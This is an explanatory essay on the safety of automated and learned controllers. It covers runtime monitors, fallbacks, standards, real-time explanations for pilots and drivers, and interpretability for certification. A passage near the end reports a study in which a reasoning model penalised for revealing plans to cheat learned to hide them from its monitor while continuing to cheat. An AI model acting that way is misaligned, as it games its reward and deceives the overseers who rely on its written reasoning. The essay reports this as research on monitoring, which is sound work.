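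The detector is also guaranteed to detect an object only if it exceeds a certain height, which increases with distance. Suppose that height is 10 centimetres plus 1 centimetre for every metre of distance. At 42 metres, detection is guaranteed only for objects at least 52 centimetres tall. A person lying in the road may be 25 centimetres high, so detection is guaranteed only within 15 metres. To be sure of stopping for that person, the vehicle must travel no faster than about 42 km/h. Choosing the smallest object to protect therefore also sets the vehicle's speed limit.

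Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. If it has a separate monitor for each danger, engineers must decide which monitor takes priority, and the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary while avoiding the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

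### Faulty shared sensors

Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails. If one does, the monitor can miss the same dangers as the controller, just as a doctor can miss the same faint murmurs as an AI. Suppose the controller and the monitor each miss a danger once in 1,000 encounters. If a tenth of the controller's failures come from a dirty sensor that also blinds the monitor, both miss the danger at least once in 10,000 encounters, compared with once in a million if their failures were unrelated.

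A faulty sensor can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its supporting equipment and does not start a recovery if it finds a failure. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

A second copy of the same software does not protect against a mistake that both copies contain. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, experience with digital nuclear controls has shown that the main concern of this kind is software faults shared by every copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

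### Needless fallbacks

A monitor that prevents every collision may still be too cautious to use. Bansal and colleagues tested their monitor in a driving simulator, where they made the learned system miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, the learned system crashed in all 10 runs without the monitor and in none with it. When they put the obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the monitored vehicle completed only 1 route in 10 because it kept stopping for the obstacle.

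Bansal and colleagues then let the monitor use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, which raised the figure to 7 in 10. Safety standards usually forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified information like this. The researchers argue that doing so is acceptable if errors in lane detection do not cause errors in obstacle detection, and if the lane estimate is correct, which safe driving requires anyway.

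When both functions fail, a monitor that uses the lane estimate gives less protection than a separate one. Suppose a lane error alone causes a dangerous decision 20 per cent of the time, an obstacle error alone does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When both errors occur, their formulas give a 92 per cent chance of danger without a monitor, 20 per cent with a separate monitor and 56 per cent with one that uses the lane estimate. In their simulation, both estimates came from one learned model using the same cameras and laser sensor. Fog or dirt could affect both at once, so the independence they need is doubtful outside the simulator.

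Giving the learned planner information about the obstacle early is a better way to reduce needless fallbacks. In a separate simulation, this let the vehicle change lanes and finish 29 of 39 runs, and the monitor still had to approve the new plan.

For Auto GCAS, engineers based the limit on pilots' judgement. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers used the results to class an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For low flying, pilots can choose smaller safety margins, which reduce needless recoveries but give less protection. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

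### When there is no safe state

A monitor needs a fallback that works for as long as the danger lasts. An aeroplane cannot stop as a car can, but Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it can fly in a circle clear of obstacles, and that a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

Circling only delays the landing. If an aeroplane has fuel for 30 minutes and the nearest runway is 20 minutes away, it can circle for at most 10 minutes. The monitor must therefore check the fuel and the route to a runway as well as the circle.

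A safe fallback is even harder to choose for a pump delivering a drug that maintains blood pressure. The pump could continue at the last rate a doctor approved and call a nurse, but that rate may become wrong as the patient's condition changes. If no fallback stays safe until help arrives, the monitor cannot guarantee the patient's safety. The hospital then has to keep someone close by or not use the automatic controller.

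### Limits for AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published the main official guidance on such limits in industry, written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber security agencies from five other countries. It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks.

The agencies urge caution when AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise operators to limit such control when no human is in the loop. Where AI changes a plant's control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene.

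They also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system. For example, a plant might decide that a conventional controller takes over if a learned model's pressure estimate differs from a separate gauge by more than 3 per cent for 10 seconds. Operators need to practise working without the AI, or the fallback will not work in practice. The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and say these models belong mainly in business software, where they can work on data exported from the plant.

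The guidance is voluntary. For dangers that develop within a second, plants have to rely on its thresholds and fallbacks instead of human approval.

### Standards still in preparation

CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that current AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, not industrial control. Functional safety standards, which cover equipment whose correct operation prevents harm, are only beginning to deal with AI.

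In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024). It describes risks and methods for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment (such as a runtime monitor around a learned controller), and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no binding requirements.

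Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. The first will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The second will offer guidance, according to the ISO/IEC proposal *Artificial intelligence*. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. It was at the committee draft stage when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

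Standards are further along in some industries than in others. ISO published a specification for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. ASTM, an American standards body, has published a standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, while *GURU* reports that the aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint standard for learned components. For now, manufacturers can more easily make a safety case for a learned controller with a conventional monitor around it than for one without, partly because the monitor gives certifiers a short rule to examine.

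### Changing the limits for later decisions

People also have to revise limits after seeing how they work in practice. A monitor can prevent the accidents that would have revealed a failing controller, so operators should count how often the backup takes over. If it normally takes over 5 times a month across a fleet, 15 or more takeovers would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 4,000. An operator could treat such a count as a reason to withdraw the fleet until engineers find the cause.

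*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes a temporary intervention from a lasting "reconfiguration". One type of intervention changes a system's thresholds or rules for certain future cases, and then the normal settings return. In one of Herrmann's examples, truck drivers switch off automatic braking because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspends automatic braking for a short time would avoid this. If drivers press the button at every junction, engineers should consider changing the system permanently.

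Little evidence supports the idea so far. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to test. A permanent change needs a new safety check, because frequent complaints about braking near junctions do not show that the braking is unnecessary.

Automatic expiry can be dangerous, too. Suppose an operator responds to ice by lowering the monitor's assumed braking from 5 to 2 m/s² until the next morning. If the ice is still there when the setting expires, the monitor will again intervene 60 metres too late. A temporary restriction should therefore stay until someone checks the road and lifts it, while a temporary relaxation should expire automatically.

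## Explanations given during an emergency

Even when a machine acts within limits set in advance, the person supervising it may still want to know why it has just acted. Liu and Xu argue that the system should explain its actions as it takes them, not only afterwards. In their example, an autonomous car that detects a pedestrian should brake and explain why at the same time, so that a person can understand the situation, intervene if necessary and give feedback that improves the system.

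The argument for giving explanations during an emergency has four premises: the explanation is accurate, the person can absorb it in time, it improves the person's judgement, and the person can still change the outcome. All four are plausible for a grid operator who has minutes to consider a proposal. They are much harder to meet when a vehicle must brake for a pedestrian, because the last moment to stop may pass before a spoken explanation ends.

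### Quick to compute, slow to take in

An explanation arrives in time only if

t(compute) + t(take in) + t(judge) + t(act) ≤ W

where W is the decision window. Faster software shortens only the first term. In the earlier stopping example, a car at 50 km/h has an obstacle 25 metres ahead, so braking must start within 0.93 seconds. The table assumes a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute.

| Message | Time to say it | Distance the car covers |
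|---|---|---|
| "Brake" | 0.4 s | 6 m |
| "Obstacle ahead" | 0.8 s | 11 m |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 2.8 s | 39 m |
| A 25-word account of what the camera detected | 10 s | 139 m |

After "Obstacle ahead", the driver has about a tenth of a second left to respond. The seven-word message ends one second after the car would have reached the obstacle. If the software needs 0.1 seconds to compute the reason, making it a hundred times faster saves less than 0.1 seconds, while cutting three words from the message saves 1.2 seconds. A driver can read a message faster than a voice can speak it, but must look away from the road to do so.

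*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) recommends explanations of 2 to 3 seconds when people are under time pressure. That length may suit the paper's example of a machine announcing that it is avoiding unstable debris, but it is more than twice the total time the driver has.

Grid operators have more time. In the earlier example of an overheating power line, what Mussi and colleagues call the Last Time To Decide was five minutes away. An operator who spends two minutes on the explanation still has three to test the proposal in a simulator. If a slower remedy left only one minute to decide, the operator would not have time for the same explanation. Designers therefore have to set the length of an explanation by the time left, however complicated the decision is.

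### Four messages about one danger

Suppose two aircraft are 25 seconds from their closest approach. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two kinds of message that aviation already uses for such a danger: a short-term conflict alert for the controller and a TCAS instruction for the pilot. Conventional logic normally generates both. A designer could also give the pilot a short reason or a confidence estimate.

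| Message | Example | What the pilot can do with it | What the pilot still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "Traffic" | Look for the other aircraft and get ready | Which way to go |
| Instruction | "Climb" | Act at once, if trained to | A way to tell whether the instruction is wrong |
| Short reason | "Other aircraft descending" | Compare it with the display or the view outside | A response, unless training supplies one |
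| Confidence estimate | "Collision risk 80 per cent" | Judge how seriously to take the warning | Where the danger is and what to do |

An instruction is the best kind of message when only seconds remain, but people may follow a competing instruction instead. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction to descend and TCAS's instruction to climb. They had 36 seconds left, and a warning that included the reason, such as "Climb, other aircraft descending", takes less than two seconds to say and might have helped. A crew that had practised following TCAS against a controller's instructions would not have needed the explanation.

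Giving a reason would also not prevent every failure to follow an instruction. The European radar data described earlier show that pilots often respond incorrectly, but not why. A reason might have persuaded pilots who doubted the instruction, but the extra words could have slowed down those who were startled or out of practice.

A confidence estimate is useful only if it can change what the person does. Suppose a collision does 99 times as much harm as a needless climb. The pilot should climb whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 per cent, and so should respond the same way to readings of 30 and 90 per cent. Reading the number also takes time. Designers can build the threshold into the system beforehand, as the developers of ACAS X do through the penalties they set.

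Liu and Xu's interface advice fits this pattern better than their pedestrian example does. When a sensor fails and the car returns to manual driving, they want the car to alert the driver by sight and sound and display the instruction "please take control of the vehicle immediately".

### When the reason is false

The 737 MAX accidents show that an explanation can describe a machine's reasoning exactly and still be wrong about the world. MCAS used conventional logic, so an engineer could easily have programmed it to display "Nose too high, trimming down" whenever it acted. On the Lion Air flight, the message would have been false because the sensor was misaligned.

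The message might still have helped, because the pilots did not know that MCAS existed and the message would have identified the system moving the stabiliser. If they had also seen that their other instruments contradicted the message, they might have suspected the sensor. A false reason can help a person find a fault if they have the time and a separate way to check it, but otherwise it makes the machine's mistake sound convincing.

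A better message would have been that the two sensors disagreed. But software that can detect such a disagreement can also stop acting on the readings, as Boeing's redesigned version does. Explanation is therefore most valuable for problems that a machine can detect but cannot resolve.

Checking an explanation is less useful with a learned model, because the explanation is often a separate calculation that estimates which inputs mattered most. If the estimate is wrong, the person checks a reason that did not produce the decision. They then learn little about the decision, whether or not that reason fits the evidence.

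### Telling drivers what the car is doing and why

The best-known driving experiment on this question, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), put 64 students in a simulator that braked automatically when a collision was imminent. The students drove a 12-kilometre course with hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. One group heard no message. The others heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

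Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car. However, the combined message made drivers the most anxious, and they preferred to hear only the reason. A carmaker that chose its message by customer preference would therefore have rejected the one associated with the safest driving.

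This is weak evidence about emergencies. The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions, and only the road-edge result was significant. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, a result this strong would appear in at least one of them about 6 per cent of the time. Hearing the reason made no difference among drivers who were not also told what the car was doing, although the researchers credit it with better driving in the abstract. The car braked by itself whatever the driver heard, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation helps someone correct a wrong decision.

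*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested when an automated car should explain its actions. Thirty-two people each took four simulated rides in which the car did all the driving. In one ride the car explained its action 7 seconds beforehand, in another it did so within a second afterwards, and in a third it gave no explanation. In the fourth, it explained what it planned to do and then asked for permission.

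| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust rating | Higher with an explanation beforehand than in any other ride |
| Preference | Higher with an explanation beforehand than with none or with a request for permission |
| Anxiety | No significant difference |
| Mental workload | No significant difference |
| Safety | Not measured |

Du and colleagues found that average trust across rides with an explanation before or after the action was no higher than on rides with no explanation. Participants also rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the one that explained its action and went ahead.

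One weakness of the timing result is that each type of ride had its own set of events. Only the ride with explanations afterwards included a truck that stopped abruptly, which may have lowered trust regardless of when the explanation came. Seven seconds is also a long time in an emergency. A car at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in that time, so a driver with that much warning could usually brake without help.

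*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, reports two experiments on public roads and two in a simulator. Drivers strongly preferred advance alerts, which eased their anxiety and increased their trust, but too much information overwhelmed them. These findings are good reasons to keep messages short, but they do not show that the messages prevent crashes, and higher trust would be harmful when the car is about to make a mistake.

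### Judging advice against the clock

To test whether explanations improve judgement, researchers need tasks in which the machine is sometimes wrong. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following a set of logical rules. The AI recommended a medicine and gave the intermediate symptom that justified it. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed a clock and recommended answering within 60 seconds.

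The table gives results from the first experiment, which had 159 participants. In each pair of figures, the first is without the clock and the second is with it. Inferior answers earned half marks. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

| Help | Average time | Score | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 s, 41 s | 58%, 59% | Not applicable |
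| Advice and reason shown first | 48 s, 39 s | 74%, 72% | 51%, 56% |
| Advice and reason shown after the person's own answer | 65 s, 56 s | 75%, 75% | 37%, 42% |

The rise from 51 to 56 per cent was not statistically significant. But participants who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was lifted, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who worked either entirely with time pressure or entirely without it. In this experiment, time pressure significantly increased how often people followed poor advice when they saw it before making their own decision.

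In the first experiment, people who received advice under time pressure still scored well above those who worked alone. But people often followed the advice even when it was poor and came with a reason they could check. The experiments cannot show how much the reason contributed, because the reason and the recommendation were always given together. Participants also had far more time than they would in an emergency.

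*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many people barely read explanations even without time pressure. The 283 people it analysed predicted whether university students would drop out, once before and once after seeing an AI's suggestion. Compared with a suggestion alone, the final choice took about 1.9 times as long when the relevant data was highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with a written explanation. At that rate, a written explanation would turn a two-second decision into an eight-second one.

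In some explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and the AI agreed with the participant's first choice in all of those cases, so participants had little reason to read on. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's suggestion, about the same as the AI's accuracy, so they seem to have benefited from the suggestion without studying the reasons.

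Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even when they are wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this effect in an experiment with more than 1,500 people, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). The review also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across such studies, so the effect may depend heavily on the task.

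Such persuasion can help or harm, depending on how reliable the machine is. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 80 to 90 per cent, and of wrong answers from 40 to 55 per cent. If the machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, the explanation leads the person to accept 9.5 more right answers and only 0.75 more wrong ones. If a fault means the machine is right in only 50 of 100 cases, the person accepts 5 more right answers and 7.5 more wrong ones. The explanation then does harm when the person most needs to resist the machine. Most participants in the heart-sound trial described earlier did not notice such a decline in reliability.

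None of these experiments gave a trained pilot, controller or operator a few seconds to stop a machine that was making a dangerous mistake. Such an experiment would have to compare giving people no message, an instruction or an explanation, and count both the machine's errors they corrected and the correct actions they cancelled. Until someone runs one, the case for giving explanations in these emergencies rests mostly on people's preferences and on results from slower tasks.

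### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper gives unusually detailed guidance on operational explanations for machine learning in aviation. EASA asks developers to consider whether each output that matters to the user's task needs an explanation. The explanation must be clear, valid and relevant, and it counts as relevant if the user can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. It might cover the system's goal, the factors and trade-offs involved in its decision, or the source of its data. For instance, two pilots may need to know that they are relying on the same weather source.

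The level of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Experienced users may need less detail, and time-critical situations call for concise explanations because a long explanation doesn't help if nobody can absorb it. Users should be able to request more detail.

EASA also distinguishes when the explanation should come:

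| Time | What EASA suggests |
|---|---|
| Before the operation | Training in how the system works |
| Before an action | Notice of actions that affect the operation or might startle the crew, such as lowering the undercarriage |
| During an action | Information about decisions with long-term effects |
| After an action | Explanations of time-critical actions, and further detail on request |

EASA says that in time-critical situations the user will have "no need or benefit" from an explanation in real time. This contradicts Liu and Xu's pedestrian example, and EASA has the better argument when only about a second is available. But its claim is too broad as a general rule. The Lion Air crew's situation was certainly time-critical, yet they fought MCAS for long enough to have used a short message. Designers should compare the length of the message with the time available for each function instead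 of relying on the label "time-critical".

The advice on trust also carries a risk. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail. That saves effort while the system works well, but it could leave people with the least information when a trusted system begins to fail. EASA partly addresses this by asking that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action, whatever their level of trust.

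The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It told a conference of aviation authorities that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations (EASA, 2026).

### Explaining the machine beforehand

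Defenders of explanation can reply that it does not have to come during the emergency. EASA calls the knowledge users gain in training "latent explainability". A pilot who has learned how a system behaves can work out the reason for its action without a message.

Prior knowledge also makes short messages more useful. Koo and colleagues suggest that the car could use an abbreviation the driver already knows, so that "Obstacle ahead" also means the car is about to brake. Two words then convey the content of the seven-word message, because the driver learned the rest before any emergency.

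Air traffic controllers could learn about an automated assistant in a similar way. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that resolves conflicts between aircraft and records each conflict it detected, the strategy it chose and the changes it made. Controllers and instructors can replay the record step by step after a training scenario. The developers intend these detailed views for offline use because they would burden controllers during routine work. This design judgement is sensible, but it does not show how much studying the replays improves controllers' performance.

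Training that explains a system in advance improves judgement but does not guarantee that the person can change the outcome. The two 737 MAX accidents are a rough test of this. Before the second, Boeing had told airlines which switches to use, which probably helped the Ethiopian crew identify them quickly, but the aircraft still crashed.

Displaying a system's current limits can give people time to prepare. Suppose fog halves the distance at which a car detects pedestrians, from 50 metres to 25. At 50 km/h, the driver's time to react falls from 2.7 seconds to 0.93, and no explanation at the moment of danger can restore it. If a display shows the shorter range when the fog begins, the driver can slow to 30 km/h, which raises the time to react to about 2.5 seconds. Du and colleagues cite two 2013 studies in which showing drivers the car's uncertainty improved their awareness of the situation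 and their knowledge of the car's limits.

Such displays work only for limits that the machine can detect. A camera system may detect fog but confidently classify an unfamiliar object as harmless. Similarly, instructors can teach only the failures they know about. Training also goes out of date. If developers retrain a braking model so that it reacts later to cyclists, drivers who learned the old behaviour may mistake a correct delay for a failure, or wait for braking that no longer comes when they expect it. Users therefore need a new explanation when an update changes what they see, before they next rely on the system.

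## Explanations for certification and accident investigation

An explanation that comes too late to help a driver can still help people who have months to study it. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes automatically and stops under a railway bridge, although the lane is clear. The car behind hits it, injuring a passenger. No explanation could have helped the driver in the second before the car braked, but at least four people need one afterwards.

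| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which inputs made the car brake, and what change would prevent a repeat? | The model's response to this scene and to altered versions of it |
| Certifier | Why expect safe behaviour on roads that nobody has tested? | Evidence about the model as a whole |
| Accident investigator | What happened, in what order, and how can others avoid it? | Records of the event, and evidence about the model |
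| Injured passenger | Did someone's poor decision cause this, and who has to answer for it? | The cause of the braking, and the company's reasons for its design |

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call an explanation of one output "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". Regulators mainly need global explanations before they approve a system, and investigators need both kinds after an accident. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of automated vehicles could use explanations while the car is acting. They suggest that a more powerful but less transparent model might be justifiable if engineers can still analyse incidents afterwards.

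The passenger's question is partly about the company's decisions. An analysis of the model may show that a radar echo set off the brakes, but it cannot show why the company accepted that risk. McDermid and colleagues stress that technical methods describe what a model does without justifying it. The developers have to explain why they chose the training data and the balance between false and missed activations. Minutes of design meetings may be better evidence of those reasons than any analysis of the model.

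### Why tests may not be enough

In some industries, including nuclear energy in Britain, companies must present a safety case before they can operate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensive, defensible, and valid justification" of a system's safety for a given use in a defined environment. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a car's automatic braking is acceptably safe on public roads, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

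*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a learned model often has no clear specification to check it against. Its safety case therefore depends heavily on tests.

Showing that a failure is rare takes a great deal of testing. If a system drives n kilometres without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. To show that false braking injures someone less than once in 10 million kilometres, they would need 30 million kilometres without such an injury. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 1,000 kilometres a day, would take 300 days to cover that distance. Strictly speaking, the count starts again if the developers then retrain the model.

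The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads where people will use the car. Suppose 1 per cent of real driving takes place on a kind of road missing from the tests, where the car brakes falsely and injures someone once every 1,000 kilometres. That is one injury per 100,000 kilometres overall, 100 times the limit, even though the car passed its tests.

The main argument for making explanation a condition of approval is that tests cannot cover every situation. Certifiers need another reason to expect sound behaviour in untested situations, and knowing what a model responds to can provide one. In the recall of silver cars described earlier, engineers who know that aluminium in the paint could reflect radar signals have a reason to check other paints that contain it, which a list of failed tests would not give them.

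McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where doctors must decide when a patient can come off a ventilator. The researchers trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready within the next hour. On 231 other admissions, the networks were similarly accurate, at 86.5 and 87.1 per cent.

DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activity with its activity for a neutral reference input, showed that the two networks worked differently. The slightly less accurate one gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, and more weight than the other to factors that doctors would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode. The other network relied more on age and gender.

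A regulator would want to know this, and accuracy figures alone would not have revealed it. But it doesn't prove that the first network is safer. McDermid and colleagues warn that a model can be biased even if it ignores characteristics such as gender. Agreement with doctors is also only as reliable as the doctors' knowledge. The comparison is most useful for deciding what to test next, such as whether the second network makes more mistakes with older patients.

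*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses the same medical task to show where explanations fit in a safety case, and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient. This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that explanations prove safety.

### The case for proven reliability

Medicine also provides the best argument against requiring explanations, because trials can show that a treatment works before anyone can explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood.

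Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because they believed this would make the disease less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that it did not.

On this view, regulators should test an AI system on the exact task it will perform, compare it with the alternatives and restrict it to that task. If an opaque system detects more disease than a transparent one, rejecting it for its opacity will harm patients.

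Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. This argument is reasonable for a system that advises a doctor but weak for automatic braking, because nobody interprets the output before the car acts.

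Rare events are a better reason to doubt that the medical argument applies to every life-safety system. A hospital can compare thousands of predictions with later diagnoses, but aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

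An explanation of a learned controller does not establish its failure rate. A certifier who knows that a network responds to the right features still does not know whether it fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. For very rare failures, a runtime monitor may be more persuasive than an explanation of the controller.

Past reliability is also a weaker argument when conditions change. In one case, a neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

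Defenders of opaque models can point out that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. But someone has to notice that the decision is different. Researchers noticed because a simpler model trained on the same data produced a readable rule about asthma. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the misleading pattern.

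### What an interpretable model costs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) recommends that designers avoid opaque models altogether in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. A learning algorithm can still find these rules in data.

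Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

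McDermid and colleagues are less optimistic than Rudin about interpretable models, which they say are less powerful than many other kinds. They disagree less than it seems, because Rudin's claim applies mainly to data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as a cable's age or a patient's blood pressure. She acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models too.

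In a car's braking system, the decision to brake depends on a few quantities, such as speed and distance, so engineers have little reason to use an opaque model for it. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is much harder to reduce to readable rules. If an interpretable detector missed 3 pedestrians in 1,000 and an opaque one missed 2, the interpretable detector would miss 100 more in 100,000 dangerous encounters. It would be the better choice only if its transparency helped engineers prevent more than 100 other misses.

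### Three explanations of one false activation

To see what different methods reveal, suppose that the railway bridge cast a dark shadow on the road and a steel drain cover returned a radar echo. A learned model combined the two into an obstacle score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when the score exceeds 0.8. Engineers replay the event with each input present or removed:

| Shadow | Radar echo | Obstacle score | Does the car brake? |
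|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.50 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |

Feature attribution divides the rise in the score among the inputs. One popular method uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share their joint gain. Each input receives its average effect over all the orders in which the engineers could add the inputs:

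Shadow: [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.25

Radar echo: [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] / 2 = 0.55

Together they account for the full rise of 0.80. The engineers learn that the echo contributed more than twice as much as the shadow.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change, preferably the smallest one, that would have led to a different result. Without the shadow, the score would have been 0.50 and the car would not have braked. The shadow was therefore necessary for the false activation even though it contributed less, and the attribution figures do not show that necessity. But a counterfactual does not establish which remedy is appropriate. The car would not have braked on a cloudy day, but banning it from bridges in sunshine would not be a reasonable solution.

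An interpretable rule shows the whole condition for braking. Suppose the designers had used this rule: brake if the camera and the radar both detect an object in the lane, at positions within 1 metre of each other, for at least 0.2 seconds. An engineer can see at once that the rule does not check the object's height, so the car may also brake for other flat pieces of steel in dark patches. The rule still does not explain why the camera system detected a shadow as an object, because that detection came from a learned model before the rule applied.

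The first method needs much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs need four replays, but 30 inputs that can each be present or absent have more than a billion combinations, so software has to estimate the Shapley values. DeepLIFT is faster. McDermid and colleagues report that the ventilator results took one or two minutes on a modest computer, which is far too slow for a driver but fast enough for an investigator.

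### When a plausible explanation is wrong

Many methods explain a complicated model by training a simpler one to imitate it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it were a perfect copy, engineers could use it instead of the original.

Even where the two models agree, they may rely on different inputs. Suppose most steel drain covers in a carmaker's records happen to lie under bridges, and its engineers train an imitation that uses only the camera images. The imitation might predict 90 per cent of the false activations from shadows alone. "The car mistook a shadow for an obstacle" would then sound convincing, but it would leave out the radar echo, which contributed more. The engineers might retrain the original model on pictures of shadows and never examine how it responds to steel.

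Saliency maps can also mislead people because they highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output without showing how the model used them. Rudin shows maps for one picture in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed. One test is to remove the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Another is to replace the model's learned parameters with random ones, which should change the explanation completely. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran the second test in 2018 and found that some widely used saliency methods produced much the same picture afterwards, because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. A method that fails either test should not be part of a safety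 case, though one that passes both may still be wrong.

Language models pose the same problem more persuasively because they can explain their reasoning in ordinary sentences. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide the plan but went on cheating. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have thought that the model had improved. The researchers applied this penalty deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often language models normally leave such plans out of their reasoning.

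*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still help doctors understand how a system behaves and make better decisions with it. This is a fair defence of using them as working tools. An engineer misled by an approximate explanation can discover the mistake in the next test, but a certifier who accepts the same explanation as proof may never run that test.

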